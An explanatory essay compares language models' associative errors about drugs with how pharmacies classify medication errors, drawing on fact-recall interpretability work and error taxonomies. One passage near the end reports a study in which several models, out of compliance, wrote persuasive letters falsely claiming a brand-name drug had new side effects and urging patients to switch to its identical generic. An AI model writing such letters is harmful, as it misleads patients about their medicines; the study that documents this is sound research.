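# Associative errors in language models compared with medication errors

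## What an associative error is, and why compare it with pharmacy errors

Language models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. People ask them factual questions, including questions about medicines, and some of the wrong answers are associative errors. An associative error is a wrong answer that has a strong link, in the training text or in the model's stored knowledge, to something in the question. For example, a model asked who must not take a drug may name people with a disease that the drug treats.

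Some pharmacy errors outwardly resemble a model's associative errors, such as when two drugs have similar names and a patient goes home with the wrong one. Pharmacies have categories for such errors and safeguards against them, so their experience is an obvious place to look for help with models. But the comparison rests largely on inference, because no known study both sorts a model's errors by a pharmacy taxonomy and traces those same errors inside the model.

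### One drug and three questions

Ciprofloxacin is a common antibiotic, sold as Cipro among other names. The US label for the tablets, *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (Food and Drug Administration, July 2016), lists urinary tract infections, gonorrhoea, typhoid fever, plague and anthrax among the drug's uses. A boxed warning at the top covers tendon rupture, nerve damage and the worsening of myasthenia gravis, a muscle-weakening disease. Doctors are to avoid prescribing the drug to patients with a known history of that disease.

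The table gives correct answers to three questions about the drug, alongside three kinds of wrong answer. The wrong answers are illustrations, not recorded model outputs.

| Question | Correct | Wrong-relation error | Near-neighbour error | Invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it treat? | Urinary tract infection | Myasthenia gravis | Syphilis | Short-sightedness |
| Who should avoid it? | People with myasthenia gravis | People with a urinary tract infection | People allergic to penicillin | People with blood group AB |
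| What can it cause? | Tendon rupture | Anthrax | Orange urine | Early greying of the hair |

A wrong-relation error names something that is connected to the drug, but by a different relation from the one in the question. A near-neighbour error names something that belongs to a similar drug or resembles the correct answer. For example, syphilis resembles gonorrhoea, penicillin allergy rules out amoxicillin, and orange urine is an effect of rifampicin, another antibiotic. Invented answers have no such connection to the drug or the correct answer. The errors also differ in the harm they could do to a patient. Someone who believes that ciprofloxacin treats myasthenia gravis might give it to a person with weak muscles, which it would weaken further.

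A real answer can fit more than one column. The FDA label for ciprofloxacin lists infectious diarrhoea as a condition the drug treats and diarrhoea as one of its most common side effects, so a grader who sees only the word "diarrhoea" cannot tell which relation the model retrieved.

*LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026), a study of drug knowledge in text and in models, uses myasthenia gravis to illustrate a contraindication, a condition in which a drug must not be given because the risk of harm outweighs any possible benefit. But the "Contraindications" section of the 2016 label lists only hypersensitivity to this family of antibiotics and use together with the drug tizanidine. Myasthenia gravis appears in the boxed warning, with the verb "avoid", and the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for the intravenous form kept that warning in 2022. A grader who worked from the contraindications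 section alone would mark "myasthenia gravis" as an error, so any count of model errors depends partly on the reference used for grading.

### The parts of a fact

Researchers usually break a simple fact into a subject, a relation and an object. In "metformin treats type 2 diabetes", metformin is the subject, "treats" is the relation and type 2 diabetes is the object. The disease is an indication for metformin, meaning a condition that regulators have approved the drug to treat. Another drug, ciprofloxacin, can be the subject of many such facts, each with a different relation and object.

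*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024), a study of how models recall facts, defines two sets that make the error types more exact. For a question about subject *s* and relation *r*, *S* is the set of objects true of *s* under some relation, and *R* is the set of objects true of some subject under *r*. The correct answer is in both. For "Germany has capital city", *S* includes Rhine and BMW, while *R* includes London and Canberra. A wrong-relation error comes from *S*, and many near-neighbour errors come from *R*.

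"Rhine" is easy to reject as a capital because it is a river. A crude check on the type of answer would also catch a drug swapped with its indication, because the answer would be a disease instead of a drug. Swapping an indication with a contraindication is harder to catch because both are usually diseases or other conditions of the patient. The wrong answer then has the right type, so detecting the error requires knowing the particular fact.

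A wrong answer can also be in both *S* and *R*, which the geography example does not show. Myasthenia gravis is linked to ciprofloxacin by "should be avoided in" and to another drug, pyridostigmine, by "treats", so it is in both sets when the question is what ciprofloxacin treats. Such answers are probably harder for a model to exclude than "Rhine" or "London", though this expectation follows from the definitions, not from an experiment.

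### Two meanings of "confabulation"

A fluent model output that is false or unsupported is usually called a "hallucination", whatever its cause. Several clinicians dislike the term. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) point out that a hallucination in psychiatry is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and that language models have no sensory experience. They prefer "confabulation", the production of a false memory without intent to deceive, which doctors see in dementia and after some brain injuries. In *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter to the journal *NEJM AI*, Vannacci (2026) also argues that "hallucination" wrongly implies an error of perception, and distinguishes ordinary from delusional confabulation.

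*Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) applies the clinical term "confabulation" broadly, to any coherent and confident but incorrect statement. One of its examples is an answer from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that echinocandins can treat histoplasmosis. This is also a near-neighbour error, since echinocandins are antifungal drugs and histoplasmosis is a fungal infection. The model invented a case series to support the answer. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) defines confabulation more narrowly, as filling a gap, and treats a model that repeats an error from its training data as merely misinformed. It holds that patients and models are alike in their observable behaviour but that the mechanisms are fundamentally different.

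Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use "confabulation" differently, only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An arbitrary answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the chance element in a model's choice of words. For example, when asked for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug, a model sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. The definition excludes systematic failures of reasoning and consistent errors learned from bad data. People who build detectors have adopted this usage. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes confabulated answers as arbitrary or inconsistent across repeated generations.

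Some associative errors meet this definition and others do not. The sotorasib error is arbitrary, and it is also associative because G12D differs from the right answer by one letter and names a variant of the same protein. But if a model answered "people with a urinary tract infection" every time someone asked who should avoid ciprofloxacin, the error would be associative and stable. Clinicians could call it a confabulation, but Farquhar and colleagues would not. A detector such as theirs, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, would be unlikely to catch it. Smith and colleagues suggest that the random element in a model's output probably accounts for its false details, but randomness does not easily explain an error that the model repeats every time.

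### How a transformer recalls a fact

Nearly all models in this field are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea may become "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". Each token starts as a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises one layer at a time. The list for a token at a given layer is that token's hidden state.

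Each layer adds two things to it. Attention brings in information from other tokens, through several parallel units known as attention heads. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) works on each token separately, and many researchers regard these blocks as a store of facts. In outline:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention update + MLP update

After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state of the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then uses those probabilities to select the next token.

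In these models, a token cannot attend to the tokens after it. This matters for associative errors. When a model reads "Ciprofloxacin should be avoided in people with", its hidden states for the drug's name cannot depend on the words that follow, so whatever it retrieves about the drug at that point has to serve for any question.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) gave an account of recall that later studies have built on. For each of two models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, they kept about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next token should be "Apple". They then blocked parts of the computation and observed how the answer changed, a method known as causal intervention. They describe recall as a process with three steps.

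Over the early layers, the model first enriches the subject by adding related information to the hidden state at the subject's last token. Geva and colleagues translated that state into its 50 most probable words and found that, in the later layers, close to half of them also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off early MLP blocks in GPT-2 cut this share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. The measure counts words that appear near the subject, whether or not they are true of it. GPT-2's list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, contains "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", so wrong associations can be present before the model has processed the question.

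Next, information about the relation passes to the last token of the prompt. When the researchers stopped that token from attending to the words outside the subject, the probability of the right answer fell by 35% to 45%. Stopping it from attending to the subject's tokens cut the probability by up to 60%. This effect appeared at later layers, so information about the relation seems to reach the last token before information about the subject does.

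Finally, attention at the last token extracts the answer from the subject's enriched hidden state. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the model's final answer was the top-ranked word in the attention update of at least one layer. The same answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so attention selects it from many candidates rather than copying the top-ranked one.

These findings date from 2023 and cover only correct answers from two models that are now old and small. They suggest where recall might go wrong but don't show that it does. Later work by Chughtai and colleagues, mostly on the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia, complicates the picture. They found that recall works by addition. Some attention heads promote facts about the subject whatever the relation, so "basketball" is promoted even when the prompt asks for Michael Jordan's country. Others promote many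 objects that fit the relation, such as a range of countries, with little regard to the subject. The right answer normally wins because both groups promote it. If that holds for drugs as well, both groups could promote myasthenia gravis when the question is what ciprofloxacin treats.

The location of these steps also varies. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the earlier kind of experiment on 17 models. Early MLP blocks mattered most in GPT and LLaMA models, but the earliest attention layers contributed more in models built on Qwen. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, write that the field has moved towards explaining recall by several mechanisms that act at the subject, the relation and the last token, and whose effects add together.

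*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) combines theory with experiments on small models trained on artificial facts. It proves that a subject's initial list of numbers can hold all of the subject's attributes superimposed, with a small MLP block selecting the one that fits the relation. In the experiments, training produced this arrangement. The proof covers relations that share a single set of possible answers, as indications and contraindications do. The type of answer cannot distinguish such relations, so a correct answer depends on the MLP block selecting the right attribute.

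### Three questions for the evidence

Suppose someone asks a model who should avoid ciprofloxacin, and it names urinary tract infection. The model could give this same answer because it never learned the warning about myasthenia gravis, because it stored the warning but failed to retrieve it, or because it gave "should avoid" too little weight compared with the familiar fact that the drug treats urinary tract infections.

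Before looking for causes, we need to know whether factual errors follow associations more often than chance predicts. A raw count of associative errors isn't enough, because random guessing also produces them. If three of the four wrong options in a multiple-choice question are strongly linked to the drug, a model that guesses at random will make associative errors in three quarters of its wrong answers.

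A separate question is whether pharmacies' categories describe these errors in a way that helps to prevent them. It is easy to give two errors the same name, but the comparison becomes useful if errors in the same category also respond to the same safeguard.

That depends in turn on whether studies of models' internals can distinguish between causes that produce similar errors. A model that never learned the warning needs a reliable source to consult, while one that has stored it may need only a different prompt or more time to work through the question.

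## How pharmacies classify medication errors

Pharmacies use several separate classifications for medication errors, and one error can have a label from each. When a patient goes home with the wrong tablets, for example, safety staff can record the stage of treatment at which the error arose, what was wrong, how much harm it did and why someone made it.

In *Medication errors*, Aronson (2009) defines a medication error as a failure in the treatment process that harms the patient or could do so. The definition covers every step from manufacturing a medicine to monitoring its effects, and it counts a lack of benefit as harm. It does not specify who makes the error, so it includes errors by doctors, nurses, pharmacists and carers.

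### One dispensing error, four labels

In an invented case, a doctor prescribes prednisolone, a steroid, for a patient with asthma. The pharmacist reads the prescription correctly and reaches for prednisolone, but picks up the box beside it, which holds propranolol. Propranolol is a heart drug with a similar-looking name, and people with asthma should not take it because it can narrow the airways. After two days on the tablets, the patient struggles to breathe, spends a night in hospital and recovers fully.

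The table lists the four labels. The letter for harm comes from the index of the US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP, 2022).

| Question | Label | What an investigator needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| At what stage did the error arise? | Dispensing | The prescription was right and the box was wrong |
| What was wrong? | Wrong drug | What the doctor prescribed and what the patient received |
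| How far did it reach, and what harm did it do? | Category F | The patient took the tablets and went to hospital |
| Why did it happen? | Slip | What the pharmacist meant to do |

An investigator can work out an error's stage, type and harm from the prescription, the box and the hospital notes. Whether the error was a "slip" depends on what the pharmacist intended, which those records don't contain.

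### Where the error arose and what was wrong

Safety staff usually divide treatment into prescribing, transcribing (copying an order from one record to another), dispensing, administering and monitoring. They record the stage where an error began, even if someone noticed it at a later stage. If a doctor wrote "propranolol" by mistake and the pharmacist supplied it, it would be a prescribing error, even though the pharmacist might have caught it.

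Aronson distinguishes two kinds of failure at the prescribing stage. A "prescribing fault" is a failure in the decision, such as choosing propranolol for a patient with asthma. A "prescription error" is a failure in writing the prescription, such as writing down the wrong dose after making the right choice.

A coder identifies the type of error by comparing the treatment the patient received with the one they should have received. The usual types are wrong drug, wrong dose, wrong route, wrong patient and omission, in which the patient does not get a medicine at all. NCC MERP released an extensive *Taxonomy of Medication Errors* in March 1999 to standardise such terms. But many reporting systems still have no standard terminology, according to *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model* (Krifors, Beskow and colleagues, 2026).

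These types are broader than they sound. *Analysis of Medication Errors Reported by Community Pharmacists* covers 9,046 reports from South Korea between 2013 and 2021. Of the errors labeled "wrong drug", 68.9% were therapeutic duplications, in which a patient gets two medicines that have the same effect. Only 16.1% involved a drug other than the correct one, as in the propranolol case, and 3.9% involved a known allergy.

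The share of errors at each stage also depends on who records them. In the Korean data, 89.5% of all reported errors occurred in prescribing, but 73.3% of the harmful ones occurred in dispensing. This is probably because the reporters were pharmacists. They can stop a doctor's error before it reaches the patient, but there may be no later check on their own errors. In *Incidence of medication errors in a Moroccan medical intensive care unit*, by contrast, 60% of 492 errors occurred in transcribing, 35% in ordering by physicians and 3% in dispensing.

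### How far the error reached and what harm it did

NCC MERP recognized the need for a standard index in 1996 and last revised the index in October 2022. The index has nine categories, and the same confusion between prednisolone and propranolol could be classified in any of them.

| Category | Meaning | The propranolol case |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances that could cause an error | The two boxes stand side by side on the shelf |
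| B | An error that does not reach the patient | A colleague spots the wrong box before the patient gets it |
| C | An error that reaches the patient without harm | The patient takes one tablet and feels nothing |
| D | An error after which the patient needs monitoring to confirm that there is no harm, or intervention to prevent it | A doctor checks the patient's breathing and finds it normal |
| E | Temporary harm that requires intervention | The patient wheezes and needs extra medicine |
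| F | Temporary harm that requires a hospital stay, or a longer one | The patient spends a night in hospital |
| G | Permanent harm | Lack of oxygen causes lasting brain damage |
| H | An error after which the patient needs intervention to stay alive | The patient needs a ventilator |
| I | Death | The patient dies |

In the NCC MERP index, category A covers no error, B to D cover errors without harm, E to H cover errors with harm, and I covers death. Harm includes emotional and psychological impairment as well as physical injury and pain. Category B is a near miss, meaning an error that doesn't reach the patient. Omissions never belong there because the index treats a missing dose as an error that does reach the patient.

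The pharmacist makes the same error in categories B to I. Whether the case is classified as B or I depends on whether a colleague looked at the box and how severe the patient's asthma was, so the letter measures consequences and is a poor guide to how bad the pharmacist's work was. The letters also do not rise strictly with harm. A case in which the patient needs a ventilator and then recovers completely is classified as H, one letter above a case of permanent brain damage.

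The harm categories also involve some judgement about causes. Categories E, F, G and I require only that the error "may have contributed to" the harm. A patient with asthma could have had the attack anyway, so the coder has to decide whether the propranolol plausibly contributed. The coder can make this judgement without deciding what caused the error.

### Why the error happened

The best-known classification by cause comes from the psychologist James Reason, who separated good plans carried out badly from plans that were wrong to begin with. According to *What do family physicians consider an error?*, Reason at first used "error" only for failures of execution and "mistake" for a wrong plan, but the US Institute of Medicine later used "error" for both in its report *To Err is Human*. Reason divided failures of execution into slips, which are failures of attention that show in a person's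 actions, and lapses, which are failures of memory.

Aronson applied this scheme to medicines and arrived at four types:

- A knowledge-based mistake comes from not knowing something. A doctor may not know that penicillins can cause allergic reactions, that this patient is allergic to them, or that the product co-fluampicil contains one.
- A rule-based mistake comes from applying a bad rule, or from misapplying or failing to apply a good one.
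- A slip, or action-based error, is an action that the person did not intend. For example, a doctor means to write "diltiazem" but writes "diazepam".
- A lapse, or memory-based error, comes from forgetting. For example, a doctor who knows that a patient is allergic to penicillin forgets this and gives it.

An allergic patient could receive penicillin through a mistake, a slip or a lapse, and the chart would look the same each time. Similarly, a language model's wrong answer looks the same whether the model lacks a fact or fails to retrieve it. Aronson prefers a psychological classification of medication errors to one that merely describes events, because different types of error need different remedies. He recommends teaching and computerised decision support for gaps in knowledge, better rules for rule-based mistakes, training for technical errors such as adding the wrong amount of a drug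 to an infusion, and checklists and computer systems for lapses, which are the hardest to prevent.

Aronson also concedes that the scheme focuses on people and neglects the systems they work in. The pharmacist's slip, for instance, might not have happened if someone had stored the boxes on different shelves. The objection has since broadened. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error*, a review of 60 years of theory, reports that critics question how much the whole "human error approach" helps to explain accidents.

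### How investigators infer a cause

Since the cause depends on intention, researchers interview the people who made the errors. In *Prevalence and Causes of Prescribing Errors*, ward pharmacists contacted junior doctors within 96 hours of a faulty prescription and invited them to an interview. The researchers then used the interviews to classify each error as a slip, a lapse, a mistake or a violation (a deliberate departure from a rule).

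In an interview for *What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital?*, an experienced nurse described giving a patient co-codamol, a mixture of codeine and paracetamol, instead of codeine. The patient had taken co-codamol since arriving and had only just switched. The nurse saw "codeine" but was busy, remembered the older prescription and acted on it. A chart would show only that the patient received the wrong drug, and a nurse who thought the two products were the same could have made the same error through lack of knowledge. The researchers counted this error among the 16 slips and lapses that nurses described. Four other errors were knowledge-based mistakes, one was a rule-based mistake and one was a violation. The researchers assigned no type to a further four events in which another member of staff was more involved.

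The method has weaknesses. Interviewees are reconstructing their state of mind after learning that it led to an error, and they may find it easier to admit that they were busy than that they lacked knowledge. Some errors also have more than one cause. *Prescribing errors by junior doctors* found that certain errors fitted several of Reason's classes, and it added a class for communication failures.

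Still, guessing an error's cause from its visible type would probably be worse. In *Prescribing errors in a Brazilian teaching hospital*, 34 junior doctors described 105 errors. The most common type was leaving out a medicine, but lapses, which include forgetting, ranked only fourth among the causes, after slips, violations and knowledge-based mistakes. The rankings do not link individual omissions to their causes, but they are a reason to be careful about assuming that an omission is a lapse.

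The inference is much weaker when nobody interviews the person who made the error. Lohtaja, Schoultz and colleagues (2026), in *Factors contributing to medication safety incidents observed by community pharmacists*, studied 461 Finnish reports of prescribing errors. The pharmacists who filed the reports had not made the errors and did not always hear from those who had. One researcher coded the causes from the reports' text and found at least one contributing factor in 80% of them. Of the other 94 reports, 61 contained nothing about causes and 33 stated that there was no contributing factor.

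The study's examples show that the coded cause depends heavily on what the report includes. When a patient received short-acting oxycodone instead of the long-acting form, the coded cause was a look-alike medicine. When a doctor prescribed short-acting metformin instead of the long-acting form, the coded cause was unclear procedures for renewing prescriptions. These may well be the true causes, but the visible error is the same in both cases. Another supposed cause, "incorrectly prescribed medication", only restates the error and leaves the reason unknown. The example is a patient whose doctor prescribed apixaban, which prevents blood clots, instead of the intended painkiller, oxycodone.

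### What incident reports leave out

Most hospitals and pharmacies learn about medication errors from voluntary reports, but staff report very few errors. In *What are incident reports telling us?* (2015), Westbrook, Li and colleagues compared incident reports at two Sydney teaching hospitals with the errors they found themselves. They audited 3,291 patient records and found 12,567 prescribing errors, of which staff had reported 1.2 per 1,000, or about 15. They also watched 180 nurses give 7,451 doses. At least one error occurred in 2,043 of the doses, and staff reported none of these errors.

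Results were only slightly better for serious errors. Of 539 prescribing errors likely to harm a patient, staff had detected about 22% and reported 1.3%. Most went unreported because nobody had noticed them, so encouraging staff to report more would not capture them.

Reported errors are not a random sample. Staff are more likely to report an error if it is severe or reached the patient, according to the Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Why “Benchmarking” Error Rates Is NEVER a Good Measure of Performance* (2023). Some staff do not report errors because reporting takes too long or because nothing changed after their last report. In *Medication Incidents Related to Automated Dose Dispensing in Community Pharmacies and Hospitals*, a Dutch study, some reports hardly contained enough information for the researchers to classify them.

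A count of reports also has no obvious total to divide by. The Swedish region that Krifors and colleagues studied gives about 2.7 million doses a year and records about 13,000 incidents, of which 5% to 6% are medication errors, or one report for every 3,500 to 4,200 doses. Yet observational studies they cite found errors in 11.7% to 13.2% of doses given in hospital. Even researchers who look for errors directly use different denominators. *The incidence of prescribing errors in hospital inpatients*, a review of their methods, found published rates from 0.3% to 39.1% of medication orders, and from 1% to 100% of hospital admissions.

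A hospital with many reports may therefore be safer than one with few. Of the two Sydney hospitals, the one with more incident reports had the lower rate of errors at audit. ISMP and NCC MERP both advise against ever comparing organisations by their error rates, and ISMP notes that the easiest way to improve a rate is to stop reporting. Reports are still useful for finding out what can go wrong, although no number of them can show how often it does. A single report of the propranolol case would be enough to show that the two boxes should not be kept next to each other.

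### How far coders agree

Two people who read the same report may also classify it differently. Researchers often measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007) reports a study in which 101 users of an American error database sorted 27 written scenarios with the NCC MERP index. Their kappa was 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.81), where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. It rose to 0.74 when the researchers merged the nine categories into six, which suggests that some of the disagreement was over fine distinctions. Giving users a step-by-step algorithm, on paper or on a computer, made no difference.

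Training and shared guidelines seem to improve agreement more. In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, pharmacists first coded the same patient records and discussed their differences. They then reached a kappa of at least 0.77 for the type of error and 0.76 for its potential severity. A year later, the lowest kappas were 0.95 for type and 1.0 for severity. The pharmacists coded what was wrong and how much harm it might do, so their scores do not show that coders would agree as well about slips and lapses.

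The Swedish study tested whether a language model could classify incident reports. More than 500 people had classified the region's 75,000 reports inconsistently. Pharmacists recoded 2,434 of them by consensus, either as unrelated to medication or under one of eight headings: prescription, dispensing, storage, preparation, administration, transcription, monitoring and other. Krifors and colleagues then used the recoded reports to write instructions for o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, without retraining it.

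The researchers first showed the model examples of existing classifications, but its classifications matched the human coders' only about half the time. They attribute this to inconsistency in the examples. Written rules raised agreement to about 75%. The final version added experienced pharmacists' unwritten rules of thumb and a second prompt that made the model criticise each of its own classifications.

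To test the model, two pharmacists independently classified 200 new reports from early 2024. The model's classification matched theirs on whether a report concerned medication in 192 cases (96.0%, 95% confidence interval 92.3% to 98.3%). In five of the eight disagreements, only the model classified the report as a medication error, and in the other three only the pharmacists did. One or two disagreements were plain misreadings, such as the model treating the name of a sales catalogue as a drug. Agreement on the choice of heading was lower, at 153 of 200 (76.5%). Most of those headings are stages of treatment, so even a label that describes the visible error can require considerable judgement.

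Both figures are raw agreement, and correcting for chance could matter. If the model and the pharmacists each judged half the reports to be about medication, 96% agreement would give a kappa of 0.92. If they each judged 90% to be about medication, it would give a kappa of only 0.78. The article does not report these proportions or how often the two pharmacists agreed with each other, so it is also hard to know whether 76.5% is far below what a human colleague would achieve. The article states that the model's performance matches or surpasses that of human experts, but a test that treats the experts' answers as correct cannot show that a model surpasses them.

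Krifors and colleagues also propose a way to decide which classifications a person should check. The model runs three times on each report, and each run gives two answers, a classification and a critique. If at least five of the six answers agree, the system accepts that answer. Otherwise, a person checks the report. This should catch reports that the model classifies inconsistently. But like Farquhar and colleagues' detector, it is poorly suited to catching errors that the model repeats, such as mistaking the catalogue for a drug in all six answers.

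## Confused drug names, in pharmacies and in models

The model that mistook a sales catalogue for a drug made an error about a name. Pharmacy staff also make errors about names, and these are the medication errors most like associative errors. The wrong drug is linked to the right one, usually because their names look or sound alike, and the person who picks it may know both drugs well. Models also handle some drug names badly, but it is less clear that the reason is the same.

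In the editorial *Does Tall Man lettering prevent drug name confusion errors?*, Lambert, Schroeder and Galanter (2016) put the rate of wrong-drug errors at about one per thousand orders. Confused names do not cause all of these errors, but they cause enough of them that the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP, 2024) publishes a *List of Confused Drug Names*, with pairs taken from its safety newsletters and from official lists of look-alike names.

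Look-alike, sound-alike names are similar enough in spelling or sound for people to mistake one for another. Diazepam and diltiazem, the pair in Aronson's example of a slip, are on the list of such names. Some names can be confused with several others. Hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, is listed with hydralazine, hydrochlorothiazide, hydromorphone, hydroxyurea and a brand called Hydrogesic.

### How alike two names are

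The simplest measure of spelling is edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one name into the other. Each change inserts, deletes or replaces a letter. Hydroxyzine and hydralazine both have 11 letters, and only the middle three differ:

hydr-**oxy**-zine
hydr-**ala**-zine

Changing "hydroxyzine" to "hydralazine" means replacing o, x and y with a, l and a, so the edit distance is 3. Dividing that by the names' length of 11 letters and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity of 1 − 3/11, or 0.73.

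Another measure counts shared groups of letters. Hydroxyzine contains ten overlapping pairs of letters (hy, yd, dr, ro, ox, xy, yz, zi, in, ne), and so does hydralazine (hy, yd, dr, ra, al, la, az, zi, in, ne). Six pairs occur in both names. A common score doubles the number of shared pairs and divides by the total:

similarity = (2 × 6) / (10 + 10) = 0.60

The same calculation works for sound if each name is first written as a string of speech sounds. Codeine and Lodine, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, are two letters apart in spelling but differ only in their first sound when spoken.

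The table applies both spelling measures to four pairs from the ISMP list.

| Pair | What the drugs are | Edit distance | Letter-pair similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluoxetine, paroxetine | Both antidepressants | 3 | 0.67 |
| Hydroxyzine, hydralazine | An antihistamine and a blood pressure drug | 3 | 0.60 |
| Diazepam, diltiazem | A sedative and a heart drug | 5 | 0.53 |
| Lamotrigine, levetiracetam | Both epilepsy drugs | 10 | 0.09 |

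People confuse lamotrigine with levetiracetam, though the two drugs have little in common except their first letter and their use. Spelling alone explains this poorly, so people probably confuse drugs by meaning as well. Fluoxetine and paroxetine are similar in both spelling and use, so either could explain why people confuse them.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A formula can measure how similar two drug names are, but regulators need to know whether people will confuse them. *Psycholinguistic tests predict real-world drug name confusion error rates* (Lambert, Schroeder and colleagues, 2025) tested 77 drug names on 19 pharmacists and 18 pharmacy technicians. The researchers presented each name under conditions that made it hard to see, hear or remember. Participants then typed the name they had perceived and selected it from a menu of alternatives.

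For each name, the researchers compared the error rate in these tests with the rate that a national US pharmacy chain had reported to its patient safety organisation. The two rates correlated at r = 0.50 after a logarithmic adjustment of the pharmacy rates. The tests therefore account for about a quarter of the variation between names (r² = 0.25).

The correlation between error rates in the tests and in pharmacies is useful to regulators, who have to judge one proposed name at a time and cannot know in advance which existing drug people will confuse it with. Earlier work had linked such tests only to error rates for specific pairs of names. The participants had no shelf of similar boxes and no queue of patients, which suggests that the name itself causes part of the problem. However, the pharmacy rates come from reports, which miss many errors, so the true correlation could be stronger or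 weaker.

Tall Man lettering is the best-known attempt to make similar drug names easier to tell apart. It capitalizes the letters that differ, as in hydrOXYzine and hydrALAZINE. The FDA encourages manufacturers to use it, and many hospitals use it on labels and computer screens.

The evidence that tall man lettering works is mixed. In an eye-tracking experiment, Filik and colleagues (2004) found that people made fewer errors when they picked a target drug from an array of names in this lettering. Other laboratory studies have found either a benefit or no effect, and in some of them the participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Zhong and colleagues (2016) analyzed nine years of data from 42 children's hospitals and found no significant difference in potential prescription errors before and after a 2007 recommendation to adopt the lettering. Lambert, Schroeder and Galanter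 objected that the study did not record whether or when each hospital adopted it. Hospitals that ignored the recommendation would dilute any benefit in the others.

### Two names for one drug

Most drugs have a generic name and one or more brand names, which rarely look alike. Acetaminophen and Tylenol, for example, are the same painkiller. *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models answer medical questions equally well with either name. The researchers built a test called RABBITS by replacing generic names with brand names in questions from two exam collections, MedQA and MedMCQA. Two physicians removed questions that no longer made sense, which left 378 from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA.

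Changing the drug names lowered accuracy by 1% to 10%, with an average drop of 4%. Llama-3-70B, a large open model of the time, fell from 76.6% to 69.7%. The change altered some of the larger models' answers even though, when asked directly, these models matched brand names to generic names correctly more than 97% of the time.

Gallifant and colleagues suspect contamination, meaning that the models had seen the exam questions in training and partly memorised them. They searched Dolma, a large open collection of training text, and found overlapping passages for 99% of the MedQA test questions and 34% of the MedMCQA ones. This only partly fits their explanation. If a new drug name disrupts memorised wording, accuracy should drop more on MedQA, where there was more to memorise, but it dropped more on MedMCQA. OLMo-1.7-7B, which was trained only on Dolma, lost nothing on MedQA and about three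 points on MedMCQA.

Contamination could still be the cause if a model can recognise a thoroughly memorised question after one word changes. A simpler possibility is that the models learned less about each drug under its brand name. The researchers found that generic names were more common than brand names in four large collections of training text.

In *Reliability of large language model knowledge*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to cancer drugs and to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. The models matched brand and generic names correctly in 84% to 97% of cases. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had to assign words to the brand and generic names of the same drug, it chose the brand name more often for "effective" (odds ratio 1.43) and "side effect free" (1.76). But when it wrote freely about each drug, its tone was more positive for the generic name.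 The two newer models showed few significant differences between brand and generic names in the word-assignment task, though GPT-4o also wrote more positively about generics.

The same study gave the models 1,000 multiple-choice questions about which drugs interact. Every model scored below 26%, and guessing among the four options would give 25%. Accuracy did not differ significantly between brand and generic names, but this is weak evidence that names don't matter, because a model that lacks the relevant knowledge and guesses would score about the same with either.

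A model can also make a false statement about two drug names without confusing them. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write a persuasive letter telling people that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take its generic counterpart instead. That advice makes no sense, because the two are the same drug. The test used 50 drugs from RABBITS, and earlier work had found that these models could match the brand and generic names almost perfectly. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each wrote the letter all 50 times. Llama-3-8B wrote it 47 times, and Llama-3-70B refused 21 times.

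The models probably knew all along that the two names meant the same drug, although their letters could suggest otherwise. When Chen and colleagues told them that they could reject the request, GPT-4 refused 32 times and GPT-4o refused 31 times, even though the added instruction contained no facts about the drugs. When the prompt also told them to recall how the names were related, each refused 47 times and explained that both names meant the same drug. The original error came from compliance. It resembles a pharmacist knowingly filling a wrong order, rather than picking up the wrong box.

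### The right drug with a neighbour's details

Pharmacists must also distinguish versions of the same drug. The ISMP list pairs Depakote with Depakote ER and Effexor with Effexor XR, where the extra letters mark a slow-release version. In the summer of 2025, Henry, Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o three tasks that test this kind of knowledge (*Large language models management of medications*).

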